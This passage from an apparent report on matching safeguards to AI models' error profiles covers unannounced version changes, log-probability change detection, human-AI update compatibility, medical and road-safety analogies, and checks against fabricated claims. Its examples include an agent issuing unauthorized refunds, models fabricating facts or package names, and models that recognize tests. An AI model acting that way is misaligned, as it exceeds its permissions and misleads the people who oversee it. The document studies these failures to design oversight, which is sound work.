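The Claude pair has the lowest overlap of the four pairs but exceeds chance by the most. Some questions are hard for every model, which raises the overlap between any two, so not all of the excess comes from being in the same family. Most of these pairs are also siblings rather than an old version and its replacement. The result supports reusing a sibling's difficult questions in a new test set, but not its error rate. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on the same day, yet o3 fabricated on 80 percent of the questions and o4-mini on 46 percent.

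A gap between versions can itself be unstable. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, gave models 30 mechanics problems that a changed value or assumption had made impossible, such as a beam carrying more than its collapse load. The correct response was to report "cannot solve". Claude Opus 5 did so for 23 problems and Opus 4.8 for 7, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 28 and Sonnet 5 for 3. Both differences were statistically significant on the problems reserved for the main test.

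Yang and Wang repeated the comparison about a day later with the same prompts. The Sonnet gap held, though a usage limit cut the run short and left only 10 of the 21 reserved problems to compare. The Opus gap vanished, with Opus 5 rejecting 12 impossible problems and Opus 4.8 rejecting 9. The 12 was surprising because Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 in three earlier runs. Yang and Wang could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model behind the name or whether its answers vary more than those three runs showed. An operator who had tested only once would have concluded that the new version was better, though the improvement might not appear the next day.

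They then changed the answer form so that a model could report a problem as "flawed" and describe the defect. With the new form, both Opus versions rejected all 30 impossible problems, so a weakness that had looked specific to one version largely disappeared with a change to the harness. But Opus 4.8 also solved fewer of the 30 valid problems, down from 24 to 19.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

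Opus 5's odd result raises the possibility that a model can change without a new version number. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several ways this can happen: the provider can train the model further, compress its numbers to save computing power, replace it with a smaller model trained to imitate it, or give it new standing instructions. An operator who reaches the model through an API, the interface that lets one program call another, does not see these changes directly.

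Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to detect such changes. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. The method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records these values. They fluctuate a little between identical requests, so the method repeats the request and compares averages from two periods:

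S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before − mean log probability after|

To judge whether S is too large to be due to chance, the software shuffles the "before" and "after" labels many times and counts how often the shuffled data produce a value at least as large. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeatedly asking the model 100 algebra questions.

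Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them, or about one in seven. The method can't identify what changed, and new hardware or software can trigger an alarm just as a new model can. An alarm is therefore a reason to rerun the error tests, not evidence of a new profile. The method also needs an API that returns log probabilities. Only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them.

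Where log probabilities are unavailable, the operator has to rely on the model's answers. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes one method that uses eight questions to distinguish 42 versions with more than 95 percent accuracy. It also cites research concluding that tests of outputs do not reliably detect subtle substitutions. Testing the model on a small set of the operator's own tasks may be more useful than identifying it, because the operator needs to know whether the errors have changed.

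Routing causes a similar problem by design. Some services offer several models under one name and choose between them for each request, perhaps by its apparent difficulty or by how busy the servers are. The profile of the name is then an average of the profiles behind it, weighted by how much work each model gets:

overall error rate = Σ (share of requests sent to model i × error rate of model i on those requests)

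When a provider splits traffic between two models, the number of unauthorized actions depends on which conversations each model gets, not only on how many. Suppose the furniture shop's provider sends the 2,000 monthly conversations that involve a refund or cancellation to model B, and the other 8,000 to model A. B handles only a fifth of the traffic, but all of the unauthorized actions in the shop's figures come from those 2,000 conversations, so the shop would have 150 a month, as many as if it used B for everything. If the router later sent the same conversations to A, the number would fall to 30, even though the shop had changed nothing.

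If the harness routes requests, it can select the safeguards after it chooses the model. If the provider routes them, the shop should ask the provider to return the model version with each answer, and should log it. If the provider won't disclose the version, the shop's reasonable choices are to use every safeguard that any of the possible models would need or to buy access to a fixed version.

### Overseers who have learned the old errors

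A person who works with a model for months learns where it tends to fail, but an update can make that knowledge misleading. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95 percent accuracy which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The doctor learns to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98 percent accurate overall but errs on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps trusting its predictions for them.

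To test the idea, they had paid online workers sort objects as defective or not defective with help from an AI called Marvin. A worker could accept Marvin's answer, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or give up the chance to earn the 4 cents and get a guaranteed correct answer. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time, so always accepting earned nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). Workers could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

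After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 percent. For some workers, the remaining errors were a subset of the old ones, for example only small blue squares, and their scores improved. For others, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin had got right before. Those workers did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn again which objects Marvin got wrong.

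Bansal and colleagues measure how far an update preserves what people have learned:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

Ordinary retraining can produce a version with low compatibility. In one test, a program that predicted deaths in hospital became more accurate overall after training on more data, but its compatibility was 0.40, meaning it failed on 60 percent of the cases it had previously got right.

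For an agent that rarely fails, this score will look reassuring even if all the failures are new. Suppose the shop replaces model A, which fails in 300 of 10,000 conversations, with a new version that fails in 160. Even if A handled all 160 correctly, compatibility is 98 percent (9,540 of 9,700). The share of the new version's errors that A did not make is more informative, and here it is 100 percent. Since the same version can also fail on different conversations from one run to the next, the shop should run A twice and use the share of the second run's errors that did not occur in the first as a baseline.

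Suppose also that 40 of the 160 errors are fabrications or misstated rules and 120 are unauthorized actions. Total errors have fallen by almost half, but unauthorized actions have risen from 30 to 120. Staff who reviewed A's conversations will have learned to check its statements about products and skim its refunds, but with the new version the refunds need the closer check.

Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, tried to reduce the problem by training each update to stay compatible with a particular user's experience. This improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20 percent on average and up to 300 percent for some users. A shop that rents a model can't retrain it this way, but it can tell its staff what has changed. It is uncertain how much this would help, because Marvin's errors followed a simple rule that people could learn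 in a few dozen rounds, and a language model's errors seldom follow one. Supervisors may therefore have weaker expectations about a language model, but they may take longer to replace them.

### A procedure for updates

The evidence supports treating every new version as a new model until the operator has measured it. Lee and Wang (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a study on a different topic, *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, after the newest of three Llama releases did worst on two of their three main measures.

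1. Pin the version. Request a specific dated version from the provider, not a name that always points to the latest one, and record the version with every run. Pinning buys time but doesn't last for ever. One of Sunkavalli's graders, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable to him in the middle of the study, so the shop should start testing a replacement before it is forced to switch.

2. Rerun a fixed test set on both versions. Alternate between the old and the new version so that a fault in the service affects both, and repeat the comparison on another day. Keep the judge, harness and instructions unchanged. Add some fresh tasks as well, because a set built around the old version's errors will be poor at finding new ones.

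3. Keep the old safeguards until the new profile is known, and add the common set wherever the old version's good record had justified leaving something out. If A rarely took unauthorized actions and the shop therefore let it issue refunds without approval, its successor hasn't yet earned the same freedom.

4. Compare the versions separately for each class of error, and recalculate what each safeguard is worth. In the example above, a supervisor who stops half of the unauthorized actions would avoid 60 a month after the update instead of 15. The cost per avoided error falls from nearly four and a half hours of work to a little over one. The output check moves in the opposite direction, from 135 errors avoided to 20.

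5. Test removing the old safeguards one at a time. If two checks catch the same errors, removing either one looks harmless, but removing both may not be. An output check can first run in a mode that records what it would have blocked and lets the answer through, using simulated customers. A supervisor's approval is harder to test this way, because people may review less carefully when they know that their decisions have no effect.

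6. Brief the staff who oversee the agent before the switch, with real examples of the new errors, and ask them to review more of its work for the first few weeks.

7. Keep watching. Sunkavalli calculated that rescoring the same 20 essays would detect four of the five version changes at least 86 percent of the time, while the smallest change would need about 100. A shop watching for rare errors will need far more conversations than that, so a small daily set can catch only large changes, and a random audit has to find the rest.

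Tailoring is worthwhile only if it saves more time than it takes before the next update. If measuring a profile and adjusting the safeguards takes 40 hours and saves 15 hours a month, the shop recovers that time in a little under three months. If a new version came out every two months and the shop adopted each one, it would never recover the time. Staying on a pinned version for six months often saves more time, provided that the version has no serious fault that a newer one fixes.

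Medical regulation has a precedent for making these decisions in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally reviews significant changes to a medical device before the manufacturer can sell the changed version. The manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan. Any other significant change still needs a new review. In December 2024, the agency published guidance on these plans for devices that use AI.

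The furniture shop could write its own plan before it sees any results from a new version. The plan might say that refunds go out without approval only if the upper limit on the rate of unauthorized actions is below 0.5 percent, and that the shop returns to the old version if an audit finds more than a stated number of wrongful refunds. Setting the thresholds early makes it harder for the shop to talk itself into an attractive upgrade. The comparison with medical devices is limited because a device manufacturer knows what it is changing and can confine its plan to those changes, while the shop usually learns only that a new version exists. The shop's plan can specify the tests and the response to each result, but it can't rule out any kind of change.

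## What research on human error shows about matching remedies to errors

Hospitals, factories and road-safety researchers were fitting remedies to human errors long before anyone tailored safeguards to AI models. Tailoring relies on two claims that these fields studied separately. The first is that different kinds of error need different remedies, and the second is that individuals differ enough, and for long enough, to justify giving each their own safeguards.

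### Errors and violations on the road

In 1990 James Reason and colleagues gave 520 drivers the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire, which asks how often people do things like ignoring a speed limit or selecting the wrong gear. The answers clustered into three groups: violations, dangerous errors, and fairly harmless lapses. Older drivers reported fewer violations than younger ones but just as many errors. Men reported more violations, and women reported more harmless lapses, although the researchers noted that women might have been more honest. They concluded that errors probably come from how a person processes information, and violations from motives and social pressures. If so, training might reduce errors but do little about speeding.

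Parker, Reason and colleagues (1995), in *Driving errors, driving violations and accident involvement*, found the same three types in a survey of more than 1,600 drivers. But Mattsson (2019), in *Network models of driver behavior*, points out that the 1990 study offered its psychological explanation only as a hypothesis, and that later papers cite the study as proof. Survey answers can correlate for many reasons. Studies that used the same 27-question version of the survey have disagreed about whether its questions fall into two, three or four groups.

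Mattsson's more important objection is that violations may cause errors. A driver who speeds has less time to notice a pedestrian, so enforcing the speed limit could prevent some errors too. Similarly, if the furniture shop's agent skips a required policy lookup and then misstates the policy, a harness that forces the lookup could prevent both failures.

The questionnaire studies also didn't test any remedies. To do that, researchers would have to give some drivers training and others stricter enforcement, and count errors and violations in both groups. The case for matching would be strong if training mainly reduced errors and enforcement mainly reduced violations.

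### Bar codes and medication errors

Some hospital studies come closer, because they measure how one remedy affects several kinds of error. Poon and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration*, studied a hospital that was introducing an electronic medication record with bar-code scanning. They observed 14,041 doses and reviewed 3,082 transcriptions of doctors' orders, on units with and without the system.

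| Kind of error | Without the system | With the system | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing the order | 6.1% | 0% | Eliminated |
| Giving the medicine, apart from timing | 11.5% | 6.8% | −41% |
| Errors in giving it that could harm the patient, apart from timing | 3.1% | 1.6% | −51% |
| Giving it early or late | Not stated | Not stated | −27% |
| Timing errors that could harm the patient | Not stated | Not stated | No significant change |

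The results make sense given what each part of the system does. An electronic record can remove the need to copy orders by hand, and so prevent copying errors. Scanning can reveal that a nurse has picked up the wrong medicine. But it can't make a busy nurse arrive on time, and it offers little protection if the doctor ordered the wrong medicine, because the bar code will match the order.

This was a before-and-after study in one academic hospital, so something else may have contributed to the improvement. The "potential" harm was also judged by two clinicians rather than measured by counting injured patients. But a general improvement in care wouldn't easily explain why transcription errors vanished while harmful timing errors persisted. An operator that tests a safeguard should also report results by class of error, since a fall in total errors could hide a class that the safeguard doesn't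 reduce.

### One checklist, two results

A surgical checklist is mainly a remedy for omissions and poor communication. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports the results of introducing a 19-item list in eight hospitals around the world. Before the first incision, for example, the team confirms the patient's identity and checks that any necessary antibiotics have been given. Deaths fell from 1.5 percent of the 3,733 patients studied before the change to 0.8 percent of the 3,955 studied after it, and complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent.

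The same list helped some hospitals much more than others. At one, the share of patients who received antibiotics correctly rose from 30 to 96 percent, and the complication rate fell from 21.4 to 5.5 percent. There, the list seems to have corrected an error it was designed to prevent. But another hospital was already carrying out all six measured safety steps for 94 percent of its patients before adopting the list. That figure didn't change, yet the hospital's complication rate fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. Better teamwork, which the study didn't measure, could explain the drop, as could chance or another change at the hospital.

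The study also can't separate the effect of the checklist from the effect of tailoring, because Haynes and colleagues told each hospital where its practice was deficient and adjusted the list to fit the hospital's routine.

Ontario provided a much larger test when it required hospitals to report publicly on their checklist use. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 procedures before the change with 106,000 after it, in 101 hospitals. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for deaths is consistent with a reduction of up to about 20 percent in the odds of death, but not with the halving that Haynes and colleagues reported.

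Nine of the Ontario hospitals had a significant change in complications, six for the better and three for the worse. With 101 hospitals and the usual 5 percent threshold, about five would show a significant change by chance, so there is little reason to think the checklist suited those six hospitals especially well. An operator that tests one safeguard on many models will also have to account for significant changes that arise by chance.

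The two sides debated the results in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019). Haynes and Gawande argue that checklists work when hospitals introduce them with training and support, which Ontario did not require. They cite Scotland, where deaths after surgery fell by 39 percent during a supported national programme, with no similar fall among patients who didn't have operations. Urbach and Dimick reply that the striking results come from selected hospitals or patients. In South Carolina, deaths fell by 22 percent in hospitals that completed a voluntary safety programme, but not in the state as a whole. The only randomized trial they could cite covered two hospitals. It found fewer complications but no significant reduction in deaths, and left out patients whose teams hadn't used the checklist as assigned.

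Selection can produce very large apparent effects. In a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues describe, the odds of death fell by 77 percent among patients whose teams completed the whole checklist, but did not fall among the others. Teams may have been less likely to finish the list in emergencies, when patients were in more danger. Similarly, if the furniture shop's agent decides when to look up the returns policy, conversations with a lookup may contain fewer errors only because they were easier. The shop should instead assign the lookup at random.

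Neither side has strong evidence about surgical checklists. *Safety of surgery*, an assessment of the pooled analyses, found that they agree on a benefit but rest mostly on observational studies, and rated confidence in them as critically low. A checklist plausibly helps if people actually carry out the checks. Ontario's hospitals reported at least 98 percent compliance after June 2010, but a completed form doesn't prove that anyone paid attention. Similarly, a reviewer tired of false alarms may approve a prompt without paying attention to it. Software can run a check every time, but someone still has to verify that the check catches the error.

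### Remedies tailored to barriers

The studies described so far mostly test one remedy, not the approach of choosing a remedy to fit the problem. *Tailored interventions to address determinants of practice* (Baker et al., 2015) reviews trials of that approach for Cochrane, an organization that pools medical evidence. In each trial, researchers first investigated why health professionals weren't following recommended practice, and found reasons such as lack of knowledge, lack of time and patients' expectations. They then chose interventions to address those reasons, and compared the results with those of clinics or hospitals that got no intervention or an untailored one.

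The review covered 32 trials, of which 15 had data suitable for pooling. Tailored help multiplied the odds that a patient received the recommended care by 1.56. If 60 patients in 100 would otherwise have received it, about 70 would with tailored help. If 20 would have received it, the number would rise to 28.

| Tailored help compared with | Trials pooled | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
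| No help or untailored help | 15 | 1.56 (1.27 to 1.93) |
| No help | 7 | 1.36 (0.92 to 1.99) |
| Untailored help | 8 | 1.79 (1.06 to 3.01) |
| Untailored help, leaving out one trial that used a lecture | 7 | 1.48 (1.24 to 1.75) |

The comparison with untailored help matters most for this question, but it is weaker than it looks because in seven of its eight trials, the untailored help consisted only of guidelines or other written materials, while tailored programmes often included visits, group sessions or feedback. A visit may work better than a leaflet whether or not it is tailored. Baker and colleagues conclude that they can't tell whether tailoring works better than choosing other interventions. Oddly, tailoring seemed to help more when compared with untailored help than with no help, which they suggest may be due to imprecision or chance.

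The furniture shop would make the equivalent mistake if it compared a tailored output check with an extra sentence in the agent's instructions. A good result would show that the check works better than the extra sentence, but not that the shop gained anything by choosing the check specifically for model A.

The trials also provide little evidence on how to match interventions to barriers. In 12 of the 32, researchers gave no clear reason to think their intervention would address the barriers they had found. Programmes based on a theory of behaviour, or adjusted to local conditions, did not do measurably better than the others, though the number of trials was small. None of the trials provided usable evidence on costs, which matter for tailoring because investigating barriers takes time.

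A careful diagnosis doesn't guarantee a good remedy. *Cluster randomised trial of a tailored intervention* reports that a programme to improve obesity care in England had no effect even though researchers had studied the barriers in detail. One difficulty was deciding which of the many barriers mattered most. In another trial, which Baker and colleagues include, tailored help did not improve care in gynaecology services, possibly because staff already followed most of the recommendations and could not control some of the remaining barriers.

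### Ranking remedies by how little they ask of people

Safety engineers often rank remedies by how little they depend on people's attention and memory. Removing a dangerous step comes first, followed by physical constraints that make the error impossible. Automatic checks come next, then checklists, and finally rules and training. The order of the middle ranks varies between versions of this ranking.

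| Remedy, strongest first | Hospital example | Possible counterpart for the furniture shop |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the step | An electronic record that spares staff from copying orders | The harness fills in the order number itself |
| Make the error impossible | A gas hose that fits only the correct outlet | A refund tool that rejects claims after 30 days |
| Check automatically | A bar-code scan | A comparison of the agent's reply with the policy |
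| Prompt people to check | A surgical checklist | A list of points for the supervisor to confirm |
| Tell people what to do | Guidelines and training | The agent's instructions |

The reasoning behind the ranking is sound, because a tired or distracted person can forget their training but can't force a hose into the wrong outlet. The direct evidence is weaker. In the study by Poon and colleagues, transcription errors disappeared while errors in giving medicines fell by less than half. This fits the ranking, but it compares different kinds of error. The modest advantage of active programmes over written guidelines also fits. None of the studies discussed here tested the ranking directly by randomly assigning hospitals with the same error to either a constraint or training.

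Technology near the top of the ranking can also increase errors. *Medication Errors in Intensive Care Units* describes five early studies of computerized prescribing, in which a doctor enters orders into software instead of writing them by hand. Medication errors fell in three of the studies and rose in two. The software's preset options, which staff sometimes ignored or bypassed, probably caused the increases. Highly ranked remedies are therefore worth trying first, but they still need testing.

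A constraint such as the refund tool's date check makes it less important to match the remedy to the error, because it works for any model and any cause of error. But there may be many errors that no constraint can rule out. *Accidents and Apathy*, a history of British safety regulation, quotes the Chief Inspector of Factories, who observed in 1964 that a law could require employers to fence a dangerous machine but had much less power over errors in human behaviour. Five common kinds of accident, including falls and manual handling, made up almost two-thirds of reported factory accidents in 1962, and he thought legislation could do little about them.

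### Accident-prone workers and chance

The idea that some people need more protection than others has a long history. According to *The bones of the insane*, writers on occupational health began to describe a group of unusually accident-prone workers around 1900. The statistician Major Greenwood worked for Britain's Ministry of Munitions during the First World War. In 1919, according to *Hilda Mary Woods MBE, DSc, LRAM, FSS (1892–1971)*, he and Woods published a report on how industrial accidents were distributed among individuals. They found that a minority of workers had most of the accidents, and concluded that chance alone did not explain the pattern well.

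Chance explains more of such a pattern than most people expect. Suppose 1,000 equally careful workers do equally dangerous jobs and have an average of 0.5 accidents each per year. If accidents occur independently, the Poisson distribution gives the probability that a worker has k of them:

probability of k accidents = average^k × e^(−average) / k!

| Accidents in the year | Expected workers | Accidents they account for |
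|---|---|---|
| None | 607 | 0 |
| One | 303 | 303 |
| Two | 76 | 152 |
| Three or more | 14 | 45 |

The 90 workers with at least two accidents are 9 percent of the workforce but had 39 percent of its accidents, so a manager could easily mistake them for careless people. If the manager sends them all on a safety course that has no effect, they will have about 45 accidents the next year instead of 197, and the course will seem to have cut their accidents by 77 percent. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. People chosen for an extreme result tend to be closer to average the next time, because luck contributed to that result.

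Real differences between workers leave a trace in the data. With chance alone, the variance of the accident counts equals their average. If workers also differ in their true rates, the variance is larger:

variance of counts = average + variance of true rates

If the variance in this factory were 0.75, the true rates would have a variance V of 0.25. The best simple forecast for a worker is then

expected accidents next year = average + V / (V + average) × (accidents this year − average)

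A worker with three accidents this year would be expected to have 1.33 next year, which is well above the average of 0.5 but less than half of this year's total. The formula serves the same purpose as partial pooling of models' error rates. The formula can't show whether the worker is careless or operates a more dangerous machine, so the manager would also have to compare people doing similar jobs.

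Accident proneness gradually lost favour as an explanation, but some differences between people seem to last. *Measuring Failures Proneness* describes many studies in which a questionnaire about everyday slips and lapses measured a fairly stable trait that predicted accidents. It also reports calls to treat different kinds of failure separately instead of measuring one general proneness. The same reasoning supports recording which kinds of errors a model makes as well as how often it makes them.

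Putting railings around machinery was a standard remedy even for people thought to be accident-prone. The theory that some people are unusually prone to accidents therefore ended up supporting a safeguard that protects everyone.

### Doctors who attract complaints

Bismark and colleagues (2013) found that a small minority of Australian doctors attracted a large share of complaints. Because complaints are rare, some concentration would occur even if all doctors had the same risk, and only concentration beyond that is evidence that doctors differ. *Identification of practitioners at high risk of complaints to health profession regulators* gives a rate for Australian general practitioners of 75 complaints per 1,000 years of practice. If every general practitioner had that same risk, about 7 percent of them would account for all the complaints in a given year. Over ten years, under the same assumption,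 4 percent would have three or more complaints and would account for about 17 percent of the total.

Much of the remaining difference may come from the work rather than the person. In the same study, surgeons accounted for 1.4 percent of the years worked by all health practitioners but 9.4 percent of the complaints. Men attracted complaints at 4.7 times the rate of women, but the ratio fell to 1.5 after adjustment for factors such as profession, age and working hours. In the risk score based on these results, being a surgeon adds 16 points, while sex and age together add at most 6, so a regulator using the score would mostly identify risky jobs.

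There is far more research on predicting complaints than good evidence on how to prevent them. *Risk identification and prediction of complaints and misconduct against health practitioners* found 81 relevant studies. But *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims* looked for evaluations of remedies and found mostly case series, which follow treated doctors without a comparable untreated group. Doctors usually enter a remedial programme after an unusually high number of complaints, so regression to the mean would make even a useless programme look effective. The evidence therefore can't establish whether individual remedies work for these doctors.

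### What carries over to AI models

Regression to the mean applies to models just as it does to workers. If the shop tests ten models and adds a safeguard to the one with the most unauthorized actions, that model will probably do better in the next test even if the safeguard does nothing. The shop should test the model again on fresh tasks, choosing at random which ones run with the safeguard and which run without it. It should also compare the models on the same work, or it may blame a model for having been given riskier tasks.

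A model is much easier to measure than a person. Suppose one worker averages one accident a year and another averages one every two years. An employer would need about 45 years of records on each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Models A and B take unauthorized actions in 0.3 and 1.5 percent of conversations. The shop could detect that difference just as reliably with roughly 900 independent test conversations per model, which it could run in a day. The weak evidence about accident-prone workers and doctors is therefore not a good reason to expect measured differences between models to be equally doubtful.

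Because a model can be copied, a safeguard designed for model B can protect all 10,000 of the shop's monthly conversations, while a remedy designed for one surgeon helps only that surgeon's patients. But every copy also shares the same weaknesses. A second copy of model B is more likely than a second nurse to repeat the first one's mistake, so the shop shouldn't count it as an independent check.

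The biggest disadvantage of tailoring safeguards to a particular model is the model's short life. A worker's habits may last for years, which gives an employer time to learn about them and benefit from a remedy. An organization using a model may have only a few months to do the same before the next version.

Remedies that work through a person's motives are the hardest to apply to AI models. Fines and campaigns are meant to change how drivers feel about speeding, but an operator can't fine a model, and reprimanding it only adds text to its input. Clearer instructions may still help, as they did in Ozer and Nti's coding tasks, but this is more like clarifying a confusing rule than deterring someone from breaking it. If a model ignores clear rules, the operator has to rely on permissions and checks.

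Haynes et al. and Urbach et al. both discuss the Hawthorne effect, in which people perform better because they know someone is watching. Models that recognize a test pose a similar problem in research on safeguards. But the shop can at least run the same model on the same tasks with and without each safeguard, while a hospital can't repeat an operation on the same patient with a different checklist.

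## Choosing safeguards against fabrication and misstated rules

In the furniture shop, model A fabricates in 180 conversations a month and model B in 60, while each misstates a rule in 90. The shop therefore gains more from catching fabrications if it uses A, but A doesn't necessarily need a safeguard designed specifically for it. A check that compares replies with the shop's records can work on any model, while one that relies on a signal from the model, such as its stated confidence, works only if that signal is informative.

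### Checking claims against sources

A source check has four steps. Software first splits the reply into separate claims. "The Oslo sofa is oak, seats three and arrives on Friday" contains three. The software then finds the record that should support each claim, such as the product page or the delivery schedule. A model or a fixed rule compares the two and labels the claim as supported, contradicted or not covered. Finally, the harness sends the reply, corrects it or holds it back. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that this is slow and expensive on the open web, because one sentence can yield tens of claims that each need several searches. Checking is much easier for the shop because most of the facts are in its own database.

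The check can still fail if it looks in the wrong record. *Phantom Merge* (Zhu, Guo and Dong, 2026) studies agents that choose one item but describe it with facts that don't belong to it. Suppose a customer asks for a waterproof sofa, and the agent recommends a sofa and calls it waterproof, although its product page doesn't mention water. A check that searches the whole log could find "waterproof" in the customer's request and pass the claim.

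Zhu and colleagues ran four older open models on simulated shopping, airline, telecom and retail tasks, and the models made this error in quite different ways. On the telecom tasks, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 always copied the wrong value from another record, while Mixtral always gave a value that contradicted the right record and did not come from another. Searching the whole log for the value should therefore catch Mixtral's errors but miss Qwen's.

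An operator could compare every claim only with the record of the item it describes. This should catch both versions and would be simpler than giving Qwen a stricter check. The source check would then not need to be tailored to the model, although it will find more errors with some models than with others.

### Looking up names in a registry

An even simpler check can work for names and reference numbers. Software extracts every identifier of a certain type, such as order numbers or product codes, converts each to a standard form, and looks it up in a complete list of real ones. If one isn't on the list, the harness blocks the reply or asks the model to try again.

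Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) used this method in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* to measure how often models invent software packages, which Rust programmers call crates. Their list combined the public registry, the packages that come with the language and its compiler, and alternative names from individual projects' settings files. Six models wrote code for 2,794 tasks, and 22 percent of their 48,494 package references were not on the list. The rate was lowest for Gemini 2.5 Pro (16 percent) and highest for Claude 4 Opus (27 percent).

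About 45 percent of the wrong names were real Rust modules, which are parts of a package, that the models mistook for whole packages. The most common was "thread". Of these module errors, 55 percent came from more than one model, compared with only 25 percent of the other invented names.

The lookup catches both kinds of error, whichever model wrote the code, because it relies on a list of real names. The overlap between models matters more for repairs. A table that replaces "thread" with the correct reference to Rust's standard library would help with many models, but a list of the other names one model tends to invent would be much less useful with the next.

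A lookup causes false alarms when its list is incomplete, and Zheng and colleagues could not recover every alternative name. The software that extracts the names can also make mistakes. Five of the ten most frequent "invented" names in the study are ordinary Rust names with a "t" in front, such as "tu32" and "thashset". Perhaps the software misread the tab code "\t" as the letter "t", in which case the true error rate is lower than the study reports.

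A more serious problem is that an attacker can register a name that models often invent and publish malicious code under it. The lookup will then find the name and accept it. Zheng and colleagues therefore tried to prevent the errors, with little success. Giving three open models a list of relevant packages lowered the error rates of two by 1.9 and 1.0 percentage points and raised the third's by 0.3. Asking the models to review their own work lowered the rates by 2.2 to 3.3 points. Nearly a fifth of the references were still wrong, so a lookup remains worthwhile, but it should use a list of vetted packages.

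Outsiders can't add order numbers to the furniture shop's database, so the shop is safe from that attack. But if the agent quotes another customer's order number, a simple lookup will still find it, so the shop should also check that the order belongs to the person in the conversation.

### Withholding low-confidence answers

Some claims, such as whether a fabric will fade in a sunny room, can't be checked against a record. The harness can instead get a confidence score for the answer and, if the score is below a cut-off, replace the answer with "I don't know" or a transfer to a person. The score might come from the model's own estimate, the agreement between several answers to the same question, or a detector that examines the model's internal activity.

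Asking a model how confident it is takes the fewest resources, but the answer may be useless. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested the on-device language model that Apple offers developers. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100 on factual questions, and 68 percent of its answers were both confident and wrong. The usual measure of such a signal is the AUC, which Cacioli also used for stated confidence. Apple's model scored 0.47, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, so no cut-off could have made its stated confidence useful.

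Three other small models did little better, with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.52. In larger models, the signal can be informative on some subjects and useless on others, as Cacioli found with Gemini 2.5 Pro. An operator therefore has to measure the signal for its own model and type of question before using it to withhold anything.

Pandey and colleagues had more success with sampling. They asked Apple's model each question five times and withheld the answer when the five answers differed too much. One test used 76 questions with a false premise, such as one about something that doesn't exist. The model confidently made up answers to 57 of them without the safeguard and to 2 with it. The safeguard had a much larger downside on ordinary factual questions.

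| 103 factual questions | One answer | Five answers, withheld on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 44 | 24 |
| Wrong answers | 59 | 5 |
| Withheld | 0 | 74 |

The safeguard removed 54 wrong answers and about 20 correct ones, which is worthwhile for a model that is wrong more than half the time. It would be a very bad choice for the furniture shop. If sampling removed the same proportions of model A's replies, it would stop about 165 of the 180 fabrications each month but also withhold about 4,400 good replies. A more accurate model would probably give more consistent answers, so sampling would withhold fewer good ones, but the shop would have to measure how many.

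Sampling also can't catch an error that the model makes every time. If A always describes a discontinued sofa as still on sale, all five answers will agree. The AA-Omniscience results showed that models also differ in how often they decline to answer without a safeguard. Withholding has the strongest case for tailoring of any safeguard against fabrication, because its benefits and drawbacks both depend on how the model behaves when it lacks the answer.

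### Why the evidence on detectors conflicts

A detector could provide a confidence score without requiring five answers. While a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token at each of its layers. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognize errors from these numbers. Published results conflict on whether a probe built for one model works on another.

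Obeso and colleagues trained probes to recognize invented names, dates and citations. They had five open models write long answers, and Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web to label each name or date as supported or unsupported. The best probe for Llama 3.3 70B reached an AUC of about 0.90. When they used one model's probe to check another model's text, the AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the probe's AUC on its own model's text.

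Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite in *CHORD*. In a pilot study, they trained each of three published types of detector on one of three models of similar size. The detectors worked well on the model that supplied their training data but fell to near chance on the other two. In a larger test on eight models, four types of detector had average AUCs between 0.50 and 0.52 on model families absent from their training data.

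The two teams gave their detectors different inputs. Suppose a probe trained on Llama is used to check an answer written by Qwen. In Obeso and colleagues' method, the answer is fed into Llama, and the probe examines Llama's hidden states. Deng and colleagues applied the Llama detector directly to Qwen's hidden states. A hidden state is a list of numbers, and the thousandth number in Qwen's list may represent something quite different from the thousandth in Llama's, even if the lists are equally long, as they were in the pilot. It is therefore unsurprising that the Llama detector failed on Qwen's hidden states.

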